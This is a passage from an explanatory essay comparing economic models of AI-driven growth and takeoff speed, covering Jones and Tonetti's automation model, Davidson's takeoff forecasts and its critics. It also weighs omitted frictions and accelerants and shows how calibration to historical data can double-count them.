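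The formula also assumes that displaced workers stay idle. If all the cognitive workers moved to the remaining human tasks instead, as in the ten-task example, they would double the labour available for those tasks. With σ at 0.3, GDP would then rise by about 48% rather than the headline 19%, which is still a modest gain from infinite productivity. The formula holds ordinary capital fixed too, although a richer economy would build more. It is therefore best read as an estimate of the immediate effect of a sudden advance.

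### Two simulations of the future

Jones and Tonetti add a stock of ideas to the model to see how the effects build up over decades. Ideas make people slightly more productive and machines much more productive. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output. Society spends a fixed share of output on research, so higher output leads to more ideas. Jones and Tonetti call this loop a flywheel. But ideas also get harder to find, which slows the loop. When the stock of ideas doubles, the same research budget yields only a quarter as many new ones.

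The first simulation treats AI as a continuation of past automation, with machines improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have in private business since 1950. Growth rises only from 2% to 2.5% a year by 2075. In 2060, income per person is 13% higher than if growth had stayed at 2%.

The second simulation treats AI as a break with the past and assumes that machines in every industry improve as fast as those in the computer industry, where the gap is 9.5 points a year. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless people must always do some of the essential tasks. Jones and Tonetti stress how long this takes even under such an extreme assumption. But the simulation starts in 2020, and the economy did not grow at 4.2% in the years that followed. If it began to behave this way in 2026, income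 would become infinite in the mid-2060s.

The difference between the two simulations comes down to Φ, the strength of the feedback from income to its own growth. In this model:

Φ = λ/(1 − φ) × [θₗ + θₖ · s/(1 − s)]

The first part, which describes research, equals one third. λ is 1, so doubling research spending doubles the flow of new ideas, and φ is −2, meaning that ideas get harder to find. In the second part, θₗ and θₖ measure how strongly ideas improve people and machines, and s is capital's long-run share of income. That share is about 0.36, so s/(1 − s) is about 0.57. θₗ is 0.5 in both simulations. θₖ is 4.13 in the first, which follows historical patterns, and 9.96 in the second, where all machines improve like computers. Φ is therefore (0.5 + 0.57 × 4.13)/3 = 0.95 in the first simulation and 2.06 in the second.

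Growth eventually explodes if Φ is above one; if Φ is below one, it settles at Φ·n/(1 − Φ), where n is the population growth rate of 1% a year. When Φ is 0.95, that rate is 19% a year, far above normal growth. But the economy approaches it extremely slowly, because the feedback is only just strong enough to produce any acceleration.

Each simulation also has three versions, which differ in what happens to the hardest tasks:

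- Machines eventually take over every task. Output then depends only on capital, capital's share of income rises to 100%, and growth explodes whatever the value of Φ.
- The share of tasks that people do shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. This is the baseline version, in which Φ decides the outcome.
- People always do 3% of the tasks. Growth speeds up for a time and then falls towards 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people improve, as in Baumol's economy.

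Jones and Tonetti suggest a few tasks that people seem likely to keep doing for at least several decades, including rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night.

In the first simulation, the three versions look the same for about 75 years, so no one watching GDP during that time could tell whether the economy was heading for an explosion or for stagnation. If AI follows historical patterns, whether some tasks will always need people barely affects this century's growth. It matters much sooner if machines everywhere improve like computers.

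### Numbers that are still moving

The results have changed considerably from one version to the next. In Jones and Tonetti's January 2026 version, the gap between machine and labour progress was at least five percentage points a year, and freezing automation in 1950 would have eliminated essentially all productivity growth. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde, 2026), a summary of the two economists' February seminar, puts automation's contribution to past growth at around half. By March, the share of productivity growth eliminated by the freeze was 87%.

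Φ also changed, from above one in January, even on historical patterns, to 0.95 in March. The January value implied that growth would eventually explode. The forecast for the coming decades hardly changed, with income in 2060 going from 19% above trend to 13%. Slides that Jones presented in May show faster growth in the computer-based simulation. Bayesian Investor, who heard a version of the talk, reports growth of 13% by 2040, compared with nearly 10% in the March paper. The prediction of a slow start has been much more stable than the prediction of what happens in the long run.

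The number most open to challenge is the rate at which machines took over tasks. No official statistics record it, so Jones and Tonetti estimated it with ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. In January they called these estimates the key "weak link" in their own results. The tool listed essential tasks in each industry that people could in principle do and that had existed throughout the period, then estimated what percentage of each task machines did in various years. For private business, the average share done by machines rose from about a third in 1950 to 81% in 2023. Jones and Tonetti had considered hiring research assistants instead, but thought it would take too long and that different assistants might apply different standards.

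They tested how much depends on it. These are the results for private business:

| | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3, automation rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline growth, % a year (at most) | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.9 | 1.1 |
| Machine progress minus labour progress, points a year (at least) | 2.2 | 3.6 | 6.2 | 0.1 |
| TFP growth lost after a freeze in 1950 (at least) | 57% | 87% | 134% | not given |

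If ChatGPT's estimate is twice the true rate, the smallest gap consistent with the data falls from 3.6 points to 0.1. Machines might then have improved hardly any faster than people, and a freeze in 1950 might have had almost no effect. In software, the lower limit becomes negative. These are only lower limits, so the true gap could still be large, but the data would no longer prove that it is.

A lower automation rate would do much less damage to the forecast of slow growth. Jones and Tonetti give a shortcut that links Φ to the data:

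Φ ≈ (labour progress + automation rate/(1 − σ)) / growth of total output

On historical patterns, Φ is (0.5 + 1.43 × 1.7)/3, or about 1. Halving the automation rate alone lowers Φ to about 0.57, which makes future growth slower still. If the true rate is a fifth higher than ChatGPT estimated, Φ rises to about 1.14 and growth eventually explodes. But with growth starting at 2% a year, the rough explosion-date formula puts the explosion more than three centuries away. An error in the ChatGPT estimates could therefore overturn the paper's conclusion about the past, yet growth would still be slow for the next few decades, provided that AI resembles earlier automation.

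### Would AI resemble earlier automation?

Critics who expect much faster growth mostly reject that last condition. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, accepts the model as a way to measure past automation but sees nothing in it that is specific to AI. He was writing on 11 March about the January version, whose headline results did not include the simulation based on computers. That simulation partly addresses his complaint, because it models what happens if AI breaks with the past.

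One limitation is that innovation in the model improves all machines together, whereas real firms would have strong reasons to aim research at the bottlenecks. This omission is serious because improving the slowest essential task is worth far more than making the same improvement anywhere else. A defender of the model could answer that firms have always had this incentive, so the historical rates already reflect its effects. But history can't settle whether AI makes such research more successful.

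He also objects that the model has a single stock of ideas, so it can't represent AI that improves AI in particular. The research budget makes this worse because it is a fixed share of GDP, so weak links that hold back GDP automatically hold back research too. In Davidson's model, AI labour goes straight into software research, so AI capability could rise rapidly while GDP barely moved. Jones and Tonetti's model can't produce that combination, which makes it a poor guide to capability takeoff, whatever its merits on GDP.

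Coey suggests that AI could also change the research process by helping scientists to find and combine earlier work, which would raise φ, and to choose better experiments, which would raise λ. Raising φ from −2 to −1 would increase Φ from 0.95 to about 1.4 on historical patterns, and from 2.06 to about 3.1 in the simulation based on computers. By the rough formula, the increase in the simulation would halve the time to an explosion. On historical patterns, the explosion would still be more than a century away.

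His proposal to add "digital workers" changes less than it appears to. These workers are a stock of AI labour that grows with investment and can replace people at any task. Formally, they are another kind of capital, which the model already has. In the baseline version, the productivity of machines falls to zero at the last and hardest task, so digital workers would matter only if they were still somewhat productive at that task.

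The last objection concerns tasks that people and machines do together. In the model, a better computer doesn't make anyone better at a human task, though it can raise wages by making other tasks cheaper. Coey argues that people often use AI as a partner, which could speed up the bottlenecks directly. One could reply that such a job is really two tasks, one for the person and one for the machine, but this works only if the two are separable. Coey grants that "it takes a model to beat a model", and that suggesting extensions is much easier than building them.

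Peter McCluskey, who writes as Bayesian Investor, accepts more of the model but disagrees more about the future. He expects growth of at least 30% by 2040. He thinks AI crossed a threshold about a decade ago, when systems began to transfer what they had learned from one task to another, and that data ending between 2017 and 2023 are too old to show the effect. He forecasts general-purpose robots by about 2030 that can do whichever supposedly automation-proof tasks growth requires. He argues that robots' software can already learn and that the remaining work is mostly ordinary hardware engineering.

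McCluskey says that, given his assumptions, the model should produce forecasts like his, and a rough calculation supports him. Suppose machines can do everything from 2030, capital is worth 2.5 years of output, and the economy invests 20% of output while 5% of capital wears out each year, as in the paper. Suppose also that machines improve by 10% a year, as they do in the computer industry. Growth in 2030 is then 0.20/2.5 − 0.05 + 0.10, or 13%. By 2040 each unit of capital produces about 2.7 times as much as in 2030, and growth reaches 27%, even if research has not sped up.

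The two sides therefore agree on the algebra and that growth takes off once the last human bottlenecks disappear, but they disagree about when this will happen. McCluskey's main evidence is METR's benchmark, which consists mostly of coding tasks, whereas his forecast depends on physical ones. He claims that the pattern carries over, but the measurements don't show this. Jones offers self-driving cars as a counterexample. More than twenty years have passed since driverless vehicles completed a desert race in 2005. One slow technology doesn't refute a claim about general-purpose learning, but it is a reason to seek direct evidence about robots before accepting the 2030 forecast.

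### A few slow tasks, or many small frictions

Slow growth in Jones and Tonetti's model comes from uneven progress between machines and people, and hardly at all from ordinary delays. Firms switch to machines as soon as it is profitable, without needing regulatory approval or spending years reorganising, and displaced workers find new tasks at once. The model therefore doesn't support the claim that many small frictions compound, although people sometimes cite it for that.

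If regulation and caution had slowed automation by a tenth since 1950, from 1.7% of human tasks a year to 1.53%, labour productivity would have grown about 0.24 points a year more slowly than its actual 2.3%. This estimate uses the same arithmetic as before and holds the other terms fixed. So a friction of 10% removes about 10% of growth. After 73 years the economy would be 16% poorer, but that loss comes from a single friction accumulating over time. A second friction of the same size would have a similar effect, and the model includes no further harm from having both beyond their combined effect on the automation rate.

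If machines can't do 3% of tasks at all, the third version of the simulations produces long-run growth of 0.5% a year instead of an explosion. A critic using this model against a takeoff forecast would therefore make a stronger case by identifying one essential task that will stay slow, and explaining why nobody can automate it or do without it, than by listing twenty small delays.

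## The case that missing accelerants offset or outweigh the frictions

People who defend takeoff models rarely deny that the models leave out frictions, but they argue that the models also leave out accelerants, so the forecasts are about right or even too slow. This argument can mean three things. One is that someone has weighed the omissions and found that they roughly balance. Another is that nobody knows whether most of them would speed up or slow down takeoff, so zero seems the natural guess for their net effect. The third is that the accelerants are larger. Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support the other two.

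### Davidson's weighing of his own omissions

After running his simulations, Davidson adjusted his forecast by eye to account for the Full Takeoff Model's main limitations. He expected the frictions to make takeoff about 30% longer in general, but he also added about ten percentage points to the probability that takeoff would last less than a year.

| What the model leaves out | Effect on capability takeoff | Davidson's estimate of its size |
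|---|---|---|
| Delays between developing AI and deploying it | Slower, though some measures of takeoff shorten if weak systems wait longer than strong ones | Part of the 30% |
| Time for displaced workers to move to other tasks | Slower | Part of the 30% |
| Data and training environments | Slower if they take long to produce, faster if they don't | Part of the 30%, for the work of gathering data |
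| Sudden jumps in capability | Faster | Most of the ten points; about a 6% chance of a large jump |
| Firms' incentives to invest | Slower if firms can't profit from the value they create | No figure |
| Deliberate delay because of catastrophic risk | Slower | Outside the adjustment |

A training environment is a setting where an AI system practises a task. Davidson defines a large jump as more than ten years' worth of progress at the earlier pace, all at once.

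The list is mostly frictions, yet the median takeoff time hardly changed, from 2.9 years in the simulations to 3 years in Davidson's final forecast. A 30% lengthening alone would have raised it to 3.8 years, but the extra weight on very fast takeoffs lowered it again. The omissions therefore cancel at the median but widen the forecast on both sides. The 10th percentile fell from 0.8 to 0.3 years, and the 90th rose from 12.5 to 20. For tasks in AI research alone, the frictions slightly outweigh the accelerants, and the median rises from 4.3 to 5 years.

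This supports the claim that the omissions balance, but it is one person's judgement from 2023, and Davidson described his probabilities as "still massively in flux". The 30% also applies only to capability. Davidson expects the slow movement of displaced workers, for example, to matter more in the general economy than in AI research. AI might take over a truck driver's whole job, and the driver would then need a new one. He doesn't expect AI to take over whole jobs in AI research in the same way, since a researcher who no longer has to write code can plan experiments instead. Because most of the feedback in his model runs through AI research, he doubts that modelling this delay would change capability takeoff by much. The effect on GDP could be much larger.

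The two main omissions from the *AI Futures Model* also have opposite effects. Leaving out the data bottleneck probably makes its takeoff too fast, and leaving out the automation of chip design and production makes it too slow. These effects might not cancel even if they are equally large. A shortage of data could slow the software loop from the start, whereas automated chip production would matter most after a lack of chips had stalled that loop.

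### What reviewers added

*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* compares Davidson's project to trying to forecast the industrial revolution in 1750 without knowing about electricity or aircraft. It finds errors in both directions. It argues that takeoff may be slower than Davidson estimates because he probably underestimates the gap in effective compute between AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them. He averaged several kinds of evidence, some of which only set a minimum for the gap. If one kind of evidence shows a gap of at least two orders of magnitude and another shows at least five, the gap is at least five, not three and a half.

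Including tasks that need reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error, might widen the spread from four orders of magnitude for language tasks alone to eight. At Davidson's toy rate of half an order of magnitude a year, before any help from AI, crossing the wider spread would take sixteen years instead of eight.

The reviewer also points out that growth can't reach infinity in a finite time if every round of improvement has to wait some minimum time for deployment. Suppose the first doubling of software quality takes a year, and each later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. Without any delay, infinitely many doublings would take four years in total. Adding a one-month wait to each doubling rules out that mathematical explosion, but twenty doublings, a millionfold improvement, would still take only 5.7 years, about 40% longer than without the wait.

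Another critic, whom Davidson encouraged to publish, gave five arguments in 2023, all of them reasons to expect delay: worsening data, language models' weakness at abstract reasoning, smaller gains in GDP, more duplicated work among researchers, and a possible war over Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips. The critic estimated that duplicated work could move full automation from 2040 to 2045, and that an invasion of Taiwan could cause a 20-month delay.

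The arguments for frictions are mostly about when takeoff starts, not how fast it goes. A war that ended before AI could do 20% of cognitive tasks, for example, would delay takeoff without slowing it. The Full Takeoff Model already includes duplicated work as an input, so the dispute there is over its value rather than its omission. The argument about abstract reasoning was made before developers trained models to reason at length, so it is less convincing now.

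### A new paradigm can count on either side

The most important accelerant on most lists is a new paradigm. Leaving it out makes the Full Takeoff Model too slow only if the model is right to assume that the methods of 2020 could, with enough compute, produce AI able to do every cognitive task. In that case, a new paradigm would let researchers build such AI sooner. But if those methods aren't enough, progress stalls until researchers find a new paradigm.

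Davidson's strongest case for a slow takeoff includes the need for new paradigms, one of the bottlenecks he didn't model. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* says instead that it would not be shocking if some new trick pushed the field "rapidly over the finish line" within a few years.

The reviewer's example is chain of thought, in which a language model writes out its reasoning before it answers. It gets new abilities from an already trained model, so a measure based on savings in training compute largely misses it.

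Davidson's toy calculation, which forecasts an eight-year takeoff, shows how much the difference matters. If researchers find a new paradigm worth two orders of magnitude along the way, takeoff takes four years, and the forecast is four years too long. If the old methods instead stop working after four years and researchers need another six to find the same paradigm, takeoff takes ten years, and the forecast is two years too short.

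A new paradigm can also change how much each further unit of compute is worth. The reviewer compares two designs of neural network, the older LSTM and the transformer, which most language models use. The two perform equally well with about 3.5 × 10^18 FLOP of training. Beyond that, the transformer's advantage grows with scale:

LSTM compute for the same result / C₀ = (transformer compute / C₀)^1.18

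C₀ is the amount of compute at which the transformer and the LSTM perform equally well. An LSTM would need about ten times as much compute to match a transformer trained with 10^24 FLOP, and about 1,400 times as much to match one trained with 10^36 FLOP. Someone who measured the advantage at the smaller scale and assumed it was constant would underestimate it at the larger scale by a factor of about 150. The reviewer suggests that three such advances could bring the error to a factor of several million.

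That is probably too high. The 10^36 in Davidson's scenario is effective compute, much of which comes from better software, so the largest training run would use far fewer actual operations. If it used 10^30 operations, the error would be about 12-fold from one advance and about 1,700-fold from three. The error from three would still cover most of Davidson's four orders of magnitude. But the exponent comes from a single comparison between two designs, and later advances needn't have the same exponent.

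There is also some evidence against sudden jumps. AI took decades to cross the range of human ability in chess, Go and checkers. Davidson suggests this progress was slow partly because investment grew slowly and AI wasn't helping with the research. Past paradigm changes may already be part of the measured trend, in which case adding another of ordinary size to a model would double-count its effect.

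### More money

The Full Takeoff Model already includes a surge of investment. After the "wake up", the share of the world's AI chips that goes into the largest training run triples every year until it reaches a cap, and world spending on AI chips doubles about every three years. But the model may be missing a bigger surge. In Davidson's strongest case for a fast takeoff, investment in AI rises ten- to a hundredfold very quickly because the economic and military incentives are so strong.

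Spending ten times as much would save about two years at the toy rate of half an order of magnitude a year. But this can happen only once, because a company that already uses most of the world's AI chips can't increase its share tenfold. In 2023 Davidson thought the share of AI chips used in the largest training run could grow by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, and expected this room for growth to shrink to a factor of 10 to 100 by 2030. Extra spending also faces frictions, because chip factories are very hard to expand and new researchers take years to become useful.

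Investment could matter more outside AI research. In a review of growth models, Trammell and Korinek conclude that machines able to do all production work, including making more machines, would raise growth dramatically even without faster research. Automating research alone might not have that effect.

*Catchup growth technical note*, from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), describes the same feedback from machines to output and back to machines. The size of the resulting takeoff depends on how much people invest, how fast machines wear out and whether land, energy or materials run short. If two dollars of machines produce one dollar of output a year and 5% of machines wear out each year, an economy that invests 20% of its output grows by 0.2/2 − 0.05, or 5% a year. An economy that invests 60% grows by 25% a year. A model that assumed today's saving rate would miss most of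 that growth. It would also overestimate how long the growth could last if it ignored limits on land and energy.

### AI that is better than people

Takeoff models mostly treat AI as a very large supply of cheap workers, and some critics think this misses what AI could do by being better than any person. This objection is weaker for tasks that AI has already taken over, because the ceilings in a CES model, such as the eightfold limit when AI does half of all tasks, already allow for unlimited output on those tasks. Greater skill can raise those ceilings only if it also helps with the tasks that people still do.

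The Full Takeoff Model discounts additional research effort because researchers duplicate each other's work and get in each other's way. At the default setting, it raises the increase in effort to the power of 0.7, so 100 times as many researchers produce about 25 times as much progress. Readers of Davidson's report objected that one researcher who works faster doesn't duplicate anything. If AI's advantage came entirely from thinking 100 times as fast, progress could be 100 times as fast, and the model's estimate would be too low by a factor of four. This assumes that experiments speed up as well, which they might not.

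*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* also predicts that AI will do cognitive work that no person could do, perhaps including keeping every paper in a field in mind at once. A model with a fixed list of human tasks leaves this out. But if σ is below one, new abilities add much only when they replace or relieve a bottleneck.

### Improvements that spill over between fields

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025), in *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, quote the boldest version of the case for accelerants, that once AI can automate AI research, the automated engineers will solve whatever bottlenecks remain. Their own conclusion is more conditional. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson, Halperin and colleagues model several research fields that help one another. Better software and better chips both make AI labour more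 plentiful in every field. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth accelerates without limit if these technological and economic feedbacks are together strong enough to overcome the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

A stripped-down version with only two fields shows how this works. Suppose the amount of AI labour is software quality times hardware quality. Let f be the share of a field's research that AI does, and let r be the returns to research in that field, measured as Davidson measures them for software. If AI labour grows by 10%, research effort in the field grows by about f × 10%, and its technology eventually improves by about r × f × 10%. Adding the two fields together gives the total feedback:

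r(software) × f(software) + r(hardware) × f(hardware)

If the sum is above one, a 10% increase leads to a further increase of more than 10%, and growth accelerates. This version combines tasks in a Cobb–Douglas form, so it does not yet include weak links.

Davidson estimates r at about 5 for hardware and 1.25 for software. Suppose a missing friction has cut the software figure to the threshold of 1. If AI also does 5% of hardware research, the sum rises by 5 × 0.05 = 0.25, back to 1.25. Even if r in software were only 0.8, the sum would be 1.05. So a small amount of automation in another field can offset a friction that would otherwise have stopped the software loop. If AI also did 5% of the work of producing goods, the economic loop would add roughly another 0.05.

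Davidson and colleagues find a similar result in their published simulation. When they fit the model to recent trends in AI, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research in other fields leads to infinite growth within six years. The hardware contribution in the two-field example is less certain than the arithmetic makes it look, because it assumes that past returns to chip research will continue. Davidson's case for a slow takeoff includes the possibility that these returns are falling fast. New chip designs also help only after someone has built the factories to make them.

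Weak links make the condition harder to meet. Davidson and colleagues conclude that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. How fast is that? Suppose AI labour is so plentiful that only the remaining human tasks limit research, and let h be the share of tasks that people still do. By the same reasoning that gave the eightfold ceiling, research output is proportional to h^(−1/(1 − σ)). Suppose also that better software reduces the human share according to h = S^(−η), where S is software quality and η measures how quickly improvement turns into automation. Then:

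research output ∝ S^(η/(1 − σ))

Growth accelerates if r × η/(1 − σ) is above one, which means η must be above (1 − σ)/r. Acceleration also requires r to be above one in this example, because AI labour isn't really unlimited and chips are fixed. With r = 1.25 and Davidson's σ of two thirds, η has to be above 0.27, so each doubling of software quality must remove at least 17% of the remaining human tasks. With the same r and Jones and Tonetti's σ of 0.3, each doubling must remove at least 32%.

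If software doubles about once a year, as Davidson estimated in 2023, automation in AI research would have to be roughly ten to twenty times as fast as the 1.7% a year that Jones and Tonetti estimated for American business. This may well be possible, because research at an AI company is very different from American business as a whole, and coding has been among the easier kinds of work to automate. But AI also has to keep taking over the last few tasks. If people always do 3% of the research, h stops shrinking and the feedback from automation ends. Davidson and colleagues' forecast differs from Jones and Tonetti's largely because they consider a faster rate of automation.

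Spillovers can also happen when someone applies an idea from one field to another. Astronomers used existing algorithms to sharpen the first blurred images from the Hubble Space Telescope, and doctors later used the same algorithms in early medical screening. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) studies whether AI would encourage more of this. In its model, firms choose how different the ideas they combine are. Combinations of distant ideas fail more often but lead to larger advances when they work, and AI makes distant ideas easier to combine.

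But AI also helps a firm's competitors. Innovations come more often, so each one earns profits for a shorter time before another replaces it, which makes risky projects less attractive. Under some conditions, firms try more distant combinations as AI takes over the first research tasks, then return to safer ones as it takes over more. Growth may keep rising because innovations are more frequent, or it may rise and then fall. The model's research tasks combine as in the Cobb–Douglas function, so it has no weak links in research, and the weaker incentive to take risks would be a friction in addition to them.

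There is some evidence of such narrowing. A study of scientific papers from 1980 to 2025, cited by Bazzichi and colleagues, found that researchers who adopted AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, while the range of topics narrowed by 4.63%. More productive researchers may have been quicker to adopt AI, so the threefold difference doesn't measure AI's effect on their output.

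### Lists that grow on both sides

A critic can make a fast takeoff look very unlikely by listing ten things that must all go right. If each has a 70% chance, the product is below 3%. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the "multiple-stage fallacy". Almost any event can seem improbable if someone splits it into enough stages and gives each a modest-looking probability.

Multiplying the stages' probabilities is correct, but each one must be conditional on all the earlier stages having gone well, and people tend to judge each stage based on today's conditions. If companies have already found the money, chips and electricity for a huge training run, the next few steps are probably easier than they look now. With a 70% chance for the first stage and a 95% chance for each of the other nine, given the earlier ones, the product is 44%. People are also reluctant to give a stage a probability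 as high as 95%, and they forget that some stages may be avoidable.

The complaint also applies to frictions, although they reduce speed rather than probability. A critic who multiplies ten guessed slowdowns of 20% can always make the total slowdown larger by adding an eleventh.

The same method of multiplying probabilities works just as well for accelerants. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the chance that each of three feedback loops could sustain acceleration alone at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. If the loops' failures are independent, multiplying their probabilities (0.5 × 0.35 × 0.2) gives a 96.5% chance that at least one loop could sustain acceleration.

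Forethought concludes only that acceleration is more likely with all three loops than with any one of them. The 96.5% would be right only if the loops failed for unrelated reasons, and they might not. If ideas became much harder to find in software, the same could easily happen in chip design. If the failures overlapped as much as possible, the chance that at least one loop worked would be 80%, the same as for chip production alone. The true figure could be higher than either calculation suggests, because several loops that are each too weak can still succeed together, as in the two-field example. These are probabilities that acceleration happens, not estimates of how fast it would be. Forethought's work also overlaps with that of Davidson, Halperin and their colleagues, so it doesn't independently confirm their model.

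Davidson partly avoided the problem by making one estimate, the 30%, for all the frictions together instead of multiplying a guess for each. A single estimate can also be wrong, but it doesn't grow each time someone thinks of another friction.

### Not knowing the sign

We know which way some of the omissions push. Davidson had no doubt that slow movement of workers delays takeoff or that a sudden jump shortens it. Even if both lists can grow forever, uncertainty about direction justifies a best estimate of zero total effect at most for items such as data and new paradigms, which could go either way.

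Even when missing factors are as likely to speed takeoff up as to slow it down, assuming they have no net effect is not entirely neutral. Suppose a model predicts a takeoff of three years, and the truth is equally likely to be twice as fast or twice as slow. Takeoff then lasts either 1.5 or 6 years, an average of 3.75 years, so the model's takeoff is too fast if we average durations. But the average speed is 1.25 times what the model predicts, so its takeoff is too slow if we average speeds.

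Ignorance doesn't make errors cancel either. Someone who knows a coin is fair can expect between 40 and 60 heads in 100 tosses, because the heads and tails largely offset each other. But for someone who knows nothing about the coin and considers every degree of bias equally likely, every total from 0 to 100 heads is equally likely, even though they would still give even odds on any single toss.

Modellers might tend to leave delays out of takeoff models because delays are tedious to model and differ from one industry to another. Or they might tend to leave out inventions because nobody can describe them in advance. Either habit would make many omissions skew a forecast in the same direction. A forecaster who can't tell which habit is stronger has a reason to widen the forecast in both directions, but no reason to expect the errors to cancel.

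## Whether historical data already contain the omitted effects

A takeoff model's parameter values can reflect an effect that its equations omit. Modellers often calibrate their parameters, which means setting them so that the model reproduces past data. If researchers wasted some effort during the years the data cover, the estimated returns to research are already lower as a result, and so is the forecast. Slowing the forecast further to allow for wasted effort counts the same friction twice. Accelerants can be double-counted too, because past data also include the effects of past breakthroughs.

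### How calibration absorbs duplicated research

In an appendix to his *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson works through an example involving the Full Takeoff Model's discount for duplicated work. The model applies this discount by raising research input to a power λ (0.7 by default) to get effective effort.

Davidson's r, the number of software doublings per doubling of cumulative effort, now refers to effective effort. If research input grows at a steady rate, effective effort grows at λ times that rate. The running total of effective effort eventually grows at this rate too, and software quality grows r times as fast as the total:

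growth of output = λ · r · growth of research input

Past data show how fast output and research input grew, but they don't show λ and r separately. Suppose research input grew by 20% a year and software quality by 25%, so λ·r is 1.25. A modeller who ignores duplication sets λ to 1 and gets an r of 1.25, while one who sets λ to 0.7 gets an r of about 1.79.

Davidson forecasts that research input will grow by 25% a year after investors wake up to AI. At that rate, the first modeller predicts software growth of 1 × 1.25 × 25%, or 31%, and the second predicts 0.7 × 1.79 × 25%, also 31%. Leaving out the friction lowered the first modeller's estimate of r by exactly enough to offset the omission.

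The threshold for a self-accelerating software loop doesn't change either. When the model includes duplicated work, the loop speeds up if λ·r is above one, and both modellers put λ·r at 1.25. But multiplying the first modeller's r of 1.25 by a λ of 0.7 gives 0.875, which wrongly implies that the loop will slow down. The 2023 critic who thought duplicated work could delay full automation by five years made this mistake if they lowered λ without raising r.

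### What happens when research speeds up

The two forecasts match only while research input grows at a steady rate. Davidson notes that if input starts to grow faster, duplication lengthens the lag before output also grows faster, so takeoff is slower than a model without duplication predicts.

If growth in research input suddenly triples, from 20% to 60% a year, both modellers predict that software growth will eventually triple too, from 25% to 75%. The rise is gradual because the running total of research at first still consists mostly of work from the slower years. Software growth reaches the halfway point of 50% after 2.3 years without duplication and after 3.3 years with λ at 0.7. In the long run, software reaches any given level about nine months later than the model without duplication predicts.

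The difference is larger if AI suddenly adds many researchers. With ten times the research input, progress is at first ten times as fast without duplication but only five times as fast with it. If input then goes back to growing at its old rate, software eventually becomes about 18 times better than it would otherwise have been in both versions, but this takes longer with duplication.

Calibrating a takeoff model to historical data accounts for an omitted friction or accelerant only if its proportional effect on progress remains constant as progress speeds up.

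### Delays that don't shrink

Many frictions take a fixed amount of time, however fast research is. Suppose each generation of a technology has needed 24 months of research followed by six months of construction and approvals. A modeller who knows only that a new generation arrives every 30 months attributes all of that time to research. If AI makes research ten times as fast, the model predicts a new generation every three months. But research would take 2.4 months and construction and approvals would still take six, so each generation would take 8.4 months. The predicted progress is 2.8 times too fast, even though the model fitted the past data perfectly.

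The historical data include the six months, but their share of each generation rises from a fifth to 71% after the speedup. The table sorts some of the main omissions this way.

| Omission | Do past data include it? | What would change its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated research | Yes, while research input grows steadily | A sudden rise in research input |
| Building chip factories | At past speeds | New designs arriving faster than factories can produce them |
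| Approval procedures | At past speeds, in data on actual use | Faster progress, unless regulators speed up too |
| Power connections | Only for years when data centres had to wait for them | Much larger data centres |
| Physical limits | Mostly not | Progress coming close to the limit |
| Past paradigms | Yes, if they arrived during the years covered | Their gains running out |
| Future paradigms | Only at the past rate and size | Larger or more frequent breakthroughs |

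The first few years of a takeoff may reveal frictions that earlier data didn't, such as limits on chip supply. Nvidia earned only about $10 billion from data centres in 2022, so, as Davidson points out, a buyer who wanted $100 billion worth of AI chips that year couldn't have got them at any reasonable price. Data from years of ordinary growth in demand would barely show this limit. The Full Takeoff Model tracks chip production separately, so a critic can't simply add the whole delay caused by limited chip supply to its forecast.

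How much physical limits slow progress depends on how far it has gone, not on how fast it is going. Davidson models this by making r fall steadily towards zero as hardware and software approach their limits. For example, if r is 2 when hardware is six orders of magnitude from its limit, r falls to 1 when three remain. He finds that this hardly affects his results as long as the hardware limit is at least 10^25 FLOP per dollar.

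The choice of data also matters. Davidson's estimate of r for software comes from research results. The time a hospital takes to approve a new system doesn't affect those results, so calibrating to them can't account for that delay. Jones and Tonetti's estimates come from the American economy since 1950, so their automation rate already reflects decades of regulation and slow adoption, even though their equations include neither. Frictions that are mostly missing from one model can therefore be mostly double-counted if they are added to another.

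### Where past algorithmic progress came from

Whether past data already include the effect of new paradigms depends on how much past progress came from those paradigms. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, a gain of roughly 2.5 times per year. It attributes a sevenfold gain to the transformer, which is about 20% of the total on a logarithmic scale and equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. It finds no clear slowdown after the transformer's arrival. By these estimates, even a very important paradigm was one of many contributions to a fairly steady trend.

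Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found a much more uneven pattern in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They removed modern components from a small transformer, usually one at a time, and measured how much extra compute it then needed to perform as well as before. Most components cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together cut it by less than a factor of ten.

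They then trained transformers and older LSTMs of different sizes. The transformers' advantage grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as the target became harder, much as the reviewer of Davidson's report had argued. Extrapolating to the compute developers used in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain. The move from LSTMs to transformers contributed a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and training data, known as Chinchilla scaling, contributed another factor of 3.7. Together they make up 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

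The 88% figure depends on a long extrapolation, because the largest model in these experiments had only 29 million parameters. Gundlach and colleagues also cite an argument by Whitfill that the estimated 22,000-fold total may be about ten times too high, because better algorithms and larger training runs arrived together, which makes their effects hard to separate.

Their result also suggests a problem with estimating r. The compute used to train notable models grew about fourfold a year. If the transformer's advantage grows with compute, measured efficiency keeps rising as training runs get larger, even if nobody invents anything. A modeller who attributes all of that rise to research will overestimate r.

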